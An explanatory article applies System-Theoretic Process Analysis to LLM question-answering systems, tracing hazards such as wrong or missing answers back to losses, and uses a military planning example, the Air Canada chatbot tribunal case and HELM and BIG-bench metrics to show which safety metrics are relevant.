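# Choosing safety metrics for LLM question-answering systems by tracing hazards to losses

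## What are losses, hazards and metrics in a question-answering system?

A question-answering system is software that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, often from a particular set of documents. Many such systems now use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. An LLM can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and people act on what they read, so developers test these systems before anyone relies on them. The tests produce numbers called metrics. Whether a metric is relevant to safety depends on what could go wrong for the people who use the answers. Safety engineers analyse this in terms of losses, hazards, unsafe behaviours and constraints.

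*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applies this vocabulary to a system for military planners. Schulker, a data scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presented the analysis in a fifteen-minute talk on 17 January 2024, at a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held to gather advice on secure software development for AI models.

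Commanders and their staffs pass on directives through detailed planning orders, each more than 100 pages long. Schulker asked whether a question-answering system could save planning time. Planners save time because they don't have to read the order, but a planner who hasn't read it is less likely to notice a wrong answer.

### The path of a question

A common design for such a system is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software finds passages in a document store and the language model answers from them. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), based on work at MITRE for the US Department of Defense, divides the software into two components. The retrieval component contains an embedding model and a vector database, and the generation component contains the LLM and the prompt its developers write.

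Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the order into short passages. The embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The document store keeps each vector with its passage.

Suppose a staff officer, the user, wants to know when the engineers will have a certain bridge open. The officer types the question into an interface, which may check who is asking and block improper requests. The embedding model converts the question into a vector *q*. The retriever compares *q* with the vector *p* of each stored passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

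similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

It returns the few passages with the highest values. The software puts these into a prompt with the question and standing instructions, such as to answer only from the passages. The language model writes an answer, the interface displays it, and the officer or a superior makes a decision, perhaps to send a column of vehicles to the bridge at a certain hour.

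In this design the language model does not receive the whole order. Aalto University's *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use*, a page of course material, gives an example in which an assistant handles a question about a student's late submission after an illness, using three fragments: a rule on late penalties, a note that staff must review medical cases by hand, and a schedule entry with the original deadline. If a fourth document had changed the rule, the model could not have taken the change into account.

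### From the loss back to the component

Safety engineers start with the outcomes they want to prevent. Schulker used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that works from losses to hazards, unsafe control actions and the scenarios that cause them. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as involving something of value to stakeholders. Losses include death, mission failure, leaks of sensitive information and anything else the stakeholders find unacceptable.

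In the planning case, Schulker's loss is a planning decision based on faulty information. Charnetzki and Pomales would place that decision one step before the loss, since in their model a user enters a query, the software generates an output, the user takes an action or decision, and only then may harm occur. The handbook's definition of a loss still covers Schulker's choice, because an armed force may find such decisions unacceptable even when they turn out well. Treating the decision as the loss is also convenient, because a developer can find out whether a decision rested on a wrong answer, while the outcome of an operation depends on the weather, the enemy and many other factors.

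A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear power plant. Engineers can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The loss is people dying, which depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, and engineers can't control those. In Schulker's chain, the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer. The worst case might be an officer with ten minutes to spare and no colleague who remembers the right figure. The wrong answer is still a hazard if the officer checks the order and avoids a loss.

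The analyst decides how much of the surroundings counts as part of the system. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. Schulker draws the boundary widely. His list of 17 unsafe behaviours includes a human not overseeing the system's outputs, so the officer is part of the system and the design has to allow for what officers do.

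An unsafe control action, or unsafe component behaviour, is an action or output of one component, or the absence of one, that produces a hazard in some context. Leveson and Thomas insist on specifying the context because, for example, an aircraft's automatic brake is necessary during landing but dangerous during take-off. Similarly, a retriever is right to return nothing if the order doesn't mention the bridge, but returning nothing is unsafe if page 63 gives the time.

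In Schulker's chain, a wrong answer can start in the embedding model, the retrieval of context or the LLM's response. To see how these differ in the bridge example, suppose page 63 gives the opening time of the "crossing site" as four hours after the operation begins, and a later amendment changes it to six hours.

- The embedding model may fail to bring "bridge" and "crossing site" close together, so that a passage about some other bridge, due at four hours, ranks higher.
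- The retriever may return page 63 and leave out the amendment.
- The LLM may receive both passages and write "four hours" anyway.

The officer sees the same answer each time, and the column waits two hours on the river bank. A test of final answers would detect the error but not show where in the system it arose.

The last link is the safety constraint, a requirement that prevents an unsafe behaviour or a hazard. Leveson and Thomas derive system-level constraints by inverting the hazard. Here, the constraint is that the system must return answers that agree with the order in force. They also add constraints for when the hazard occurs anyway, for example that somebody must detect a wrong answer before anyone acts on it.

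Schulker's entries are data curation, automated testing and a retraining interval. These are things a team does, whereas the handbook's constraints are conditions the system must meet. The handbook warns against choosing solutions too early because better ones may go unnoticed. Schulker is working a level lower, on components, where a developer eventually has to build something. But a developer can test such a measure only after writing down the condition behind it. "Data curation" might become a rule that the store holds no passages replaced by an amendment. A "retraining interval" might become a limit on how long the embedding model can go without retraining while planners adopt new terms.

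The chain also applies outside military orders. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same sequence of losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints to an LLM tool that itself performs hazard analysis. One problem the paper identified was the tool emailing a report while validation errors remained open.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The planning system is a proposal with hypothetical losses, but a small-claims case from British Columbia involved a real loss. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. When Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, the site's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.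 Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November.

Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this argument on 14 February 2024 and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 were damages and the rest interest and fees.

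The case involved losses to two stakeholders. Moffatt paid full fare for last-minute flights and, the tribunal accepted, would not have taken them at that price. The airline had to pay the award and received a lot of bad publicity. The hazard was a website whose answer contradicted the airline's own policy. The surrounding conditions included a customer booking on the day of a death in the family. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, but neither the link nor a phone call that day, in which an employee quoted the approximate fare, prevented the loss. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, which matters for developers who count on users to verify answers against a linked source.

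The unsafe component behaviour is unknown because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the company had developed it before generative AI was available, so the case is not an example of an LLM failing. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests that the chatbot may have been a rule-based program with an inaccurate or outdated script. If so, the missing constraint would be that whoever changes the fare policy must also change the script. The airline told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

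### Metrics and benchmarks

One test question about claims after travel, with the policy page as the standard, would have exposed the contradiction. A metric is a rule that turns observed behaviour of this kind into a number. The most familiar is accuracy. If a tester asks *n* questions and gives question *i* a score *s*ᵢ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

accuracy = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

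A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with one or more metrics. A metric class is a group of metrics that measure one property, such as accuracy, toxicity (how often the output is abusive) or calibration (how well the system's stated confidence matches how often it is correct).

In describing AI 800-3, its report on benchmark statistics, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the items in the test set, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider range of questions those items stand for. It notes that evaluators who take the plain average may not make clear which one they mean. A planning staff needs generalised accuracy, because the next order will not be the one in the test.

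Neither is relevant to safety until somebody names a loss. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the planning system on the same 100 questions about an order. Ten concern the boundaries between units, ten concern the deadlines for reports to headquarters, and 80 concern other matters. Each version gets 95 right. Version A's five errors are all on reporting deadlines, and version B's are all on boundaries.

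| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 95% | 95% |
| 10 questions on unit boundaries | 100% | 50% |
| 10 questions on reporting deadlines | 50% | 100% |

Version B is more dangerous if the loss to prevent is one unit firing on another, but the other version is more dangerous if the loss is a headquarters planning without reports from the field. The overall accuracy of 95% is correct in both cases, so it cannot help the developer choose between the versions. Splitting the score helps, but the developer can only know where to split it after deciding which losses to prevent.

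### Which metrics matter for this use?

Developers have plenty of material to draw on. Schulker's talk listed the Department of Defense's strategy for responsible AI, statements of principle from companies and public bodies, a toolkit from the department's AI office and the usual practices of software testing. For metrics, it listed HELM and BIG-bench, two large collections of tests for language models. He then asked, from the developer's point of view, "what is relevant to safety and security in my use case?" At the end of the talk, he was still asking which metrics to use and how to interpret them.

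Later guidance has dealt more with how to run a test than with which test to run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". An international best-practice document on automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026), excludes from its scope how to interpret results and how evaluators should build their own evaluations. That is reasonable for a general document, because what a score means depends on how the system will be used, but it leaves developers to do this work themselves.

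Hazard analysis is one way to do that work, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that people who build products with machine learning seldom take steps to anticipate hazards, although STPA and older methods exist. Rismani and colleagues add that most approaches examine a dataset or a model by itself and so overlook hazards that arise when the parts work together. Charnetzki and Pomales, who cite Schulker's talk among their starting points, give two practical reasons why few teams use hazard analysis: listing hazards from scratch is slow and difficult even for experts, and published taxonomies of AI risk often define hazards in ways that cannot be tested.

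## How is an unsafe component behaviour traced to a loss?

Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes STPA in four steps. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and writes loss scenarios that explain how those actions could come about. The analyst also records which losses each hazard can lead to and which hazards each unsafe control action can lead to. A developer can use these records to trace a faulty behaviour of the retriever to the loss it can lead to.

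### Purpose: losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas suggest finding the losses by listing the stakeholders, asking what each values, and turning each value into a loss. In the planning case, a planner values correct information and time, and a commander also wants the order kept secret. Schulker's worked example follows a decision based on faulty information. The list below is a reconstruction, not Schulker's own, and it adds two losses because several of his 17 behaviours concern access or delay.

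- A planner makes a decision based on faulty information.
- People without authority to see the order learn what is in it.
- The staff loses planning time.

Lost time matters because saving time was the reason for proposing the system, even though it may look minor beside the other two losses. The stakeholders can rank the losses, and their ranking carries over to every later result because each one refers back to a loss.

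The hazards come next. Leveson and Thomas require each one to describe the whole system and not a component. "The retriever fails" is therefore a cause and not a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook other ways of arriving at a wrong answer. They also advise against the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it leaves open what the dangerous condition is. Three hazards cover the losses above:

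- **Wrong answer.** The system returns an answer that disagrees with the order in force or leaves out something essential. This can lead to a faulty decision.
- **Exposed information.** The system makes protected information available to someone without authority to see it. Exposure becomes disclosure when that person reads it.
- **No usable answer.** The system gives the planner nothing usable in the time available. This costs time, and in the worst case it also leads to a faulty decision, because the planner falls back on last week's figure.

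The handbook's rule of thumb is to have no more than about seven to ten hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems, has eight. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* used an LLM to analyse a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and arrived at 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which it merged into 50. The long list contained hazards the researchers would not have expected, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Developers who must eventually attach tests to the hazards will find a short list easier to work with, and they can later split any hazard that turns out to be too broad.

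### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or a program) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a control algorithm, which is its way of deciding what to do, and a process model, which is its internal picture of the process. Leveson and Thomas call a person's process model a mental model.

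A planner controls the movement of units by drafting orders for them. The planner's mental model of the situation comes from reports, colleagues and now the question-answering system. The planner also controls that system to a small extent by asking it questions. In a separate control loop, the developers choose the embedding model, fill the document store and write the prompt, and they receive feedback that includes user complaints and test results.

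An arrow in this diagram means that one part has a way to send something to another. Leveson and Thomas stress that the arrow doesn't guarantee that the message will arrive or that the receiver will act on it. For example, the planner's question may never get past the interface, which is one of the failures on Schulker's list.

The handbook also has a method for working out what feedback a controller needs. In its main example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs a signal that the aircraft is skidding, which the speed of the wheels can supply. In STPA's terms, a safety metric is feedback to the people who control the software, so the same reasoning applies to the developers of the planning system. If they are responsible for keeping outdated figures out of the answers, they need a test that measures how often such figures get in.

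### Unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each action in the diagram and asks how it could produce a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways:

- **Not providing the action.** The retriever does not return an amendment that changes the answer.
- **Providing it.** The LLM states a figure that the order doesn't contain.
- **Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The answer reaches the planner after the column has left.
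- **Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.** An officer moves to another command and can still open the order a month later.

The last category applies only to actions that have a duration. The category of providing an action includes providing too much or too little of it, or providing it in the wrong direction. The handbook describes the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst can still miss a case within one of them.

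A full entry has five parts: the source, the type, the action, the context and the link to a hazard. Schulker's fourth entry would be "the retriever (source) does not provide (type) a relevant passage (action) when the document store holds one (context), which leads to a wrong answer (hazard)". The context has to describe the actual situation, not what a controller believes it to be. An entry about a planner who acts on an old figure should therefore include the words "when an amendment has changed the figure". The planner's belief that the figure is current is a cause, so it belongs in the fourth step.

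One of Schulker's behaviours, a human not overseeing the outputs, doesn't fit any of the three hazards. Missing oversight lets a wrong answer through, but it doesn't make an answer wrong or late. Leveson and Thomas advise that if an important unsafe action doesn't lead to any listed hazard, the list may be missing one. The reconstruction therefore needs a fourth hazard, **unchecked answer**, in which an answer that nobody has checked goes into a plan.

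The table gives all 17 behaviours, slightly shortened. The types, hazards and losses are part of the reconstruction.

| Component | UCA | Behaviour | Type | Hazard | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 1 | Gives an incorrect vector | Provided | Wrong answer | Faulty decision |
| | 2 | Gives the vector too late | Late | No usable answer | Lost time |
| | 3 | Gives no vector | Not provided | No usable answer | Lost time |
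| Retriever | 4 | Does not return relevant records when they exist | Not provided | Wrong answer | Faulty decision |
| | 5 | Returns records that are not relevant | Provided | Wrong answer | Faulty decision |
| | 6 | Returns records too late | Late | No usable answer | Lost time |
| | 7 | Returns no records | Not provided | No usable answer | Lost time |
| LLM | 8 | Gives a non-factual response | Provided | Wrong answer | Faulty decision |
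| | 9 | Responds too late | Late | No usable answer | Lost time |
| | 10 | Does not respond | Not provided | No usable answer | Lost time |
| | 11 | Gives information it is not intended to share | Provided | Exposed information | Disclosure |
| Interface and whole system | 12 | Remote interface does not pass the input to the system | Not provided | No usable answer | Lost time |
| | 13 | System gives access to unauthorised people | Provided | Exposed information | Disclosure |
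| | 14 | System responds too late | Late | No usable answer | Lost time |
| | 15 | System does not pass the output to the remote interface | Not provided | No usable answer | Lost time |
| | 17 | System does not give people easily usable responses | Not provided | No usable answer | Lost time |
| Human | 16 | Does not oversee the system's outputs | Not provided | Unchecked answer | Faulty decision |

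Ten of the 17 behaviours mainly produce a late, missing or unusable answer, and only four lead directly to a wrong one. A developer who tests only whether answers are right would leave most of the list untested. But the count doesn't reflect how bad each loss is, and staff may well care more about the four that lead to wrong answers than about the ten.

The resulting loss sometimes depends on the system's design. If the retriever returns no records (UCA 7), the software might display a message saying so, and the planner loses a few minutes. Or it might pass the question to the LLM without any passages. The LLM could then produce a plausible opening time from its general training, and the likely loss becomes a faulty decision. The same applies when the embedding model gives no vector (UCA 3).

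None of the 17 UCAs is of the type that stops too soon or continues too long. The officer who keeps access after a transfer could come under UCA 13, but an analyst who checks each type separately is more likely to think of that case and test for old accounts. An answer that breaks off before its last sentence could also be of this type.

The analyst keeps a behaviour on the list even if the design already includes a safeguard against it. Leveson and Thomas argue that the safeguard may not work in the worst case, and that nobody would design a component to misbehave just because a backup exists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also disregards existing mitigations at this stage. In the planning system, a non-factual response therefore stays on the list even if every answer links to its source.

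### An answer is not a command

STPA fits the planning system awkwardly in one respect. In the handbook, a control action is a controller's deliberate act to reach a goal, usually with authority over whatever receives it. The software's answer about a bridge isn't a command, and the planner, who has authority over the software, can ignore it. On a strict reading, the control action is the planner's order to the column, and the unsafe control action is ordering it to arrive at four hours when the bridge opens at six. Most of Schulker's 17 behaviours would then belong in STPA's fourth step, as reasons the planner misunderstood the situation.

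Leveson and Thomas don't think mixing up commands and feedback matters much. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will skip it in the step on unsafe actions, but will find the same problem in the next step, when examining missing or delayed feedback. Schulker's list has the opposite mix-up and treats information as a command. This does little harm, because a message can also be missing, wrong or late.

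The risk is that the analyst stops at the answer and never considers what the planner makes of it. The handbook gives four ways in which a controller's picture can go wrong, and all four can happen to a planner:

- The planner receives incorrect information, such as "four hours" instead of "six hours".
- The planner receives correct information and misreads it, for example by taking "six hours after the start" to mean six o'clock.
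- The correct information arrives after the column has left.
- The system has no means of telling the planner something important, such as that an amendment to page 63 exists.

A test that compares answers with a reference would count the wrong figure as an error. It would count the answer that the planner misread as correct, and also the one that came too late, unless it measured time as well.

The handbook's chapter on warning signs describes the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which also works by advising a human. It warns pilots about aircraft that come too close. Its analysts worded the main hazard as TCAS causing "or contributing to" a near collision, which covers advice as well as direct control. They also specified that a pilot must not manoeuvre on the basis of a traffic advisory alone, which only displays nearby aircraft. When a resolution advisory recommends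 a manoeuvre, the pilot must carry it out immediately, even if air traffic control says otherwise.

A planning staff could adopt a similar rule that an answer is enough to find the right place in the order but not to move troops. It would also have to check whether planners follow the rule. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 after a crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the ground. The designers had assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. According to the handbook, the airline involved had not done so for a long time, and apparently nobody was assigned to check.

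### Loss scenarios: the missing amendment

In the fourth step, the analyst explains why an unsafe action would occur, or why a safe one would not have its intended effect. The handbook gives four general reasons for an unsafe action: the controller breaks down, its control algorithm is inadequate, it receives an unsafe input from another controller, or its process model is wrong. Any of these could explain why the retriever misses a relevant passage (UCA 4).

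The retriever might miss the amendment because a server that holds part of the document store is down. It might return only five passages when the relevant one ranks eleventh. The embedding model might have supplied a poor vector. Or perhaps nobody updated the search index after the amendment arrived, so it still describes an order that is no longer in force. For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could cause the same result. Someone with access to the store might insert passages that push the amendment down the ranking.

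They warn against leaving such causes as a list, because a list doesn't show how the causes combine. In the bridge example, an amendment changes the four hours on page 63 to six. A fuller scenario could add that the amendment reads only "in paragraph 3b, replace four with six".

1. The developer's software splits the documents into passages. The amendment becomes a passage of its own, without the words "bridge" or "crossing site".
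2. A planner asks when the bridge will open. Page 63 is similar to the question and ranks first. The amendment shares almost nothing with it and ranks eleventh.
3. The retriever returns the top five passages. It has missed a relevant record that exists.
4. The LLM has instructions to answer only from the passages. It writes "four hours after the operation begins" and cites page 63.
5. The planner opens the link, finds the same figure on page 63 and sends the column to arrive at four hours. This decision is the loss.
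6. The column waits at the river for two hours.

In this scenario the planner does check the source, but the page is genuine and out of date, so it supports the wrong answer. A link to the source protects against an LLM that invents figures, but not against a retriever that misses an amendment.

No component has broken down either. The software split the documents as its developer intended, the retriever returned the five most similar passages, and the LLM followed its instructions. Schulker chose STPA partly because it covers losses that occur even when every component works properly. The institute behind Schulker's analysis also teaches in a webcast (SEI, 2026) that complex systems fail through design flaws and unsafe interactions as well as component failures.

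Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to signal touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### From the behaviour to a constraint and a number

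The analyst inverts each unsafe control action into a constraint on the component, just as with a hazard. For UCA 4, the retriever must return every relevant passage in the store. The analyst can use the scenario to write a narrower constraint that is easier to test: when the answer to a question depends on an amendment, the retriever must return both the amendment and the paragraph it amends.

A developer might meet the constraint by writing the amendments into the paragraphs before splitting the order, making the retriever follow references between documents, or returning more passages. The same test would work for all of these designs.

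To see whether the constraint holds, a tester needs questions whose answers depend on amendments. For each question, somebody who knows the order marks the passages needed to answer it. The tester then counts the questions for which at least one of these passages is missing from what the retriever returned:

miss rate = (questions with a needed passage missing) / (questions that depend on an amendment)

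The failure rate should be calculated only over questions that match the context in the description of the unsafe behaviour. Suppose a test has 200 questions, of which 40 depend on an amendment. The retriever fails to return everything needed for 6 questions, all of them among those 40. Its failure rate is 3% over the whole test but 15% on the questions that depend on an amendment. The 15% rate applies when a planner asks about something that has changed.

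The formula counts a question as missed if the retriever finds only one of the two passages needed, because page 63 without the amendment produces an entirely wrong answer.

The developer must also decide what miss rate is acceptable, based on the losses. The handbook often leaves such values open at first. One of its constraints requires an aircraft's automatic brake to act within "TBD [to be determined] seconds" of touchdown. For late responses (UCA 14), the limit depends on how long planners can wait. Thirty seconds may be fine for a staff planning over several days but too long for one answering a radio call.

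Sometimes one constraint needs more than one metric. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of a system that must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does. For the planning system, a tester would measure how often answers are wrong and how many of the wrong ones carry a warning. A system that attached a warning to every answer would score perfectly on the second measure, so the tester would also have to count warnings on correct answers.

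A new safeguard can introduce its own unsafe behaviours. An example from the same paper is a check on outputs that suppresses correct answers. In the planning system, a filter that blocked every answer from an amended paragraph would prevent the mistake about the bridge, but planners would have to go back to the 100-page order whenever something had changed. The developer therefore has to add the filter to the control structure and repeat the analysis.

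### When a metric is relevant

The steps from loss to number lead to a rule for choosing metrics. **A metric is relevant to safety if a change in its value would change the judgement that some behaviour on the list is under control.**

The miss rate on amended paragraphs passes this test, because a developer could no longer claim to have UCA 4 under control if the rate rose from 1% to 15%. A toxicity score fails it for this list. If the share of abusive answers doubled, the staff would have good reason to complain, but the judgement on all 17 behaviours could stay the same. A company with a public chatbot might reach a different result, because it would probably count damage to its reputation as a loss and abusive replies as an unsafe behaviour.

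A change must also be large enough to matter. If planners can wait 30 seconds, an increase in the slowest response times from two seconds to three makes no difference to UCA 14, but an increase to 50 seconds does. The developer should set the limit before running the test, because someone who already knows the result can easily find a reason to accept a bad score.

The rule also applies to numbers that developers collect after deployment. Leveson and Thomas want every warning indicator to come with the assumption behind it, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if the assumption is false. TCAS, for example, rested on the assumption that there would be no more than 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. If traffic grew beyond that, engineers would have to recheck the calculations that depended on this assumption.

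For the miss rate, the assumption might be that the retriever finds amendments at least 99 times in 100. The developers would repeat the test whenever a new order arrived or they changed the embedding model. If the retriever missed more than 1 in 100, they could switch off answers about amended paragraphs until they had repaired it. If no result on a metric would change what the developers do, the metric probably isn't relevant to safety, however often other developers report it.

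The rule depends on how complete the list of behaviours is, because a metric for an unlisted danger will look irrelevant. Schulker compared whole classes of published metrics with the 17 behaviours and marked in a table which classes are relevant to each behaviour. He concluded that some classes are not relevant to the losses a developer must prevent.

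## Which unsafe behaviours do HELM and BIG-bench measure?

Researchers built HELM and BIG-bench, the two collections on Schulker's list, to compare language models. They did not design either one for a planning staff, so a developer has to know where the scores come from to judge how much of each would help such a staff.

### What HELM covers

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). HELM tests models on scenarios, each of which is a task in one domain and language, such as summarising English news articles. Previously, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. The team ran 30 models on 42 scenarios under the same conditions, with five worked examples in each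 prompt.

HELM aims to score models on its 16 core scenarios using seven classes of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measures 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric. Most of the other 14 would be meaningless. For example, toxicity, or how abusive a model's writing is, can't be measured on a task where the model writes nothing.

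To choose the classes, the team listed the properties that the main AI conferences cover and kept those that a tester can measure by sending text to a model and reading the reply. This excluded security and reliability, which depend on the broader system around the model; oversight and user experience, which depend on the people around it; and privacy, which depends on how its developers made it. Much of Schulker's list is about these excluded properties.

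### How HELM computes the seven classes

Accuracy in HELM is a collective name for whichever score researchers normally use on a task. Text classification uses exact match, and summarisation uses ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases. Question answering uses F1, which compares the words of the answer with those of a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

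Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. In the bridge example, the reference might be "six hours after the operation begins". If every word counts, the wrong answer "four hours after the operation begins" gets an F1 score of 0.83, because five of its six words match, while the correct answer "six hours" gets 0.5. A developer who used F1 on planning questions would have to check the numbers in the answers separately.

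For search results, HELM's accuracy class has two ranking scores. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/*k* over all questions, where *k* is the position of the first relevant passage. NDCG counts every relevant passage. In its simplest form, a relevant passage in position *k* scores 1/log₂(*k* + 1), and the tester divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. If the retriever puts page 63 first and misses the amendment, the reciprocal rank for that question is still 1, while NDCG drops to 0.61. A developer worried about missed amendments should therefore not rely on MRR.

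For calibration, the tester sorts the answers by the probability the model gave them and splits them into ten groups of equal size. If *p* is the average probability in a group and *a* is the share of right answers, the expected calibration error is

ECE = (|*p*₁ − *a*₁| + |*p*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*p*₁₀ − *a*₁₀|) / 10

A group of answers with an average probability of 90%, of which only 70% are right, adds 0.02 to the error. Liang and colleagues also report the accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest probability, and the average accuracy over all such cut-offs. They note that a model can rank its answers well from reliable to doubtful even when its probabilities are wrong. A planning staff could use such a ranking to decide which answers to check first.

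Robustness is accuracy on the worst version of each question. The tester makes several copies with small changes such as typing errors or different capitals, scores the model on all of them, and keeps the lowest score:

robustness = average over all questions of the lowest score among a question's versions

The drop can be large. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on a set of questions about stories. A second kind of robustness test changes an item's meaning so that the correct answer also changes. HELM includes this test for only two datasets, because people have to write the altered items. For the planning system, a tester could change "four hours" to "six hours" in a passage and check whether the system's answer changes accordingly.

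HELM measures fairness in two ways. First, the tester rewrites items in African American English, or swaps words that indicate race or gender, and takes the worst score across the versions of each item. Second, the tester compares accuracy between groups of people when the dataset records who wrote the text or appears in it. The model OPT needed 1.506 bits per byte to predict tweets by White Americans and 2.114 for tweets by African Americans, where a lower number means better prediction.

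Bias has nothing to do with right answers. The tester counts words in the model's output and measures how far the counts are from an even split. For gender, with *m* and *f* as the shares of male and female terms, the measure is

representation bias = (|*m* − 0.5| + |*f* − 0.5|) / 2

Five male terms and two female ones give 0.214. A similar count measures which gender appears together with an occupation such as mathematician.

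HELM measures toxicity as the share of outputs that an automatic detector, the Perspective API, classifies as abusive. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the detector marks a harmless sentence about the son of an immigrant grocer as toxic. They chose the Perspective API over newer detectors because other researchers had already documented its faults.

Efficiency covers the energy and carbon emissions of training, and the time a model takes to answer. For the answer time, the team used the formula

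time = *F*(length of the prompt) + *g* × (length of the answer)

where *F* is the time to process the prompt and *g* the time to write one token, a word or piece of a word. If the prompt takes half a second and each token takes 0.02 seconds, an answer of 100 tokens takes 2.5 seconds. The formula leaves out time spent waiting in a queue, because the team wanted to compare models and not how busy each provider's computers were. A planner who waits eight seconds in a queue and 2.5 for the answer has waited 10.5 seconds.

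### What BIG-bench covers

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is a collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022 to find out what language models can and cannot do. Contributors included teams at OpenAI and Google and many others in the AI and software communities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Unlike HELM, whose designers began with a list of what they wanted to measure, BIG-bench is a collection of datasets, each with its own metric, usually accuracy.

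Many researchers use BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 BIG-bench tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules for choosing them. The rules exclude tasks with too few examples or too many subtasks, tasks without scores from human raters, and tasks on which a model had already beaten the average rater. They also exclude tasks that need scoring other than multiple choice or exact match. The remaining tasks include ordinary language tasks, such as working out dates, and more algorithmic ones, such as evaluating logical expressions.

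The simple scoring makes the results easy to reproduce, but some tasks are easier than they look. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, note that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets about half of the questions in those tasks right. In a task on geometric shapes, the answer is "triangle" whenever the drawing instructions contain three line commands. The questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters, while a planning order runs to more than 100 pages.

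For the planning system, BIG-bench is therefore relevant to at most one behaviour, the LLM's non-factual response (UCA 8). A planner might ask what time of day the bridge opens, and the LLM would have to add six hours to the start of the operation. A model that does badly on date tasks is more likely to get this wrong. But the dates in BIG-bench don't come from an order with amendments, so a good score doesn't show that the LLM will use the right figure.

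### HELM and BIG-bench in 2026

Both collections are now largely of historical interest. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available, but nobody will add new features or leaderboard evaluations. Developers can still run the code, though the policy warns that some scenarios may stop working as outside services change.

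BIG-bench became too easy for the best models. Kazemi and colleagues report that these models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and that developers stopped including it in their reports. Their replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, swaps each of the 23 tasks for a harder one, and some of the new tasks require finding a small piece of information in a long text or ignoring distracting details. At its launch in February 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which fall sharply if a model does badly on even a few tasks. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses the benchmark and still calls the strongest models' scores modest, but the launch figures are too old to show what current models can do.

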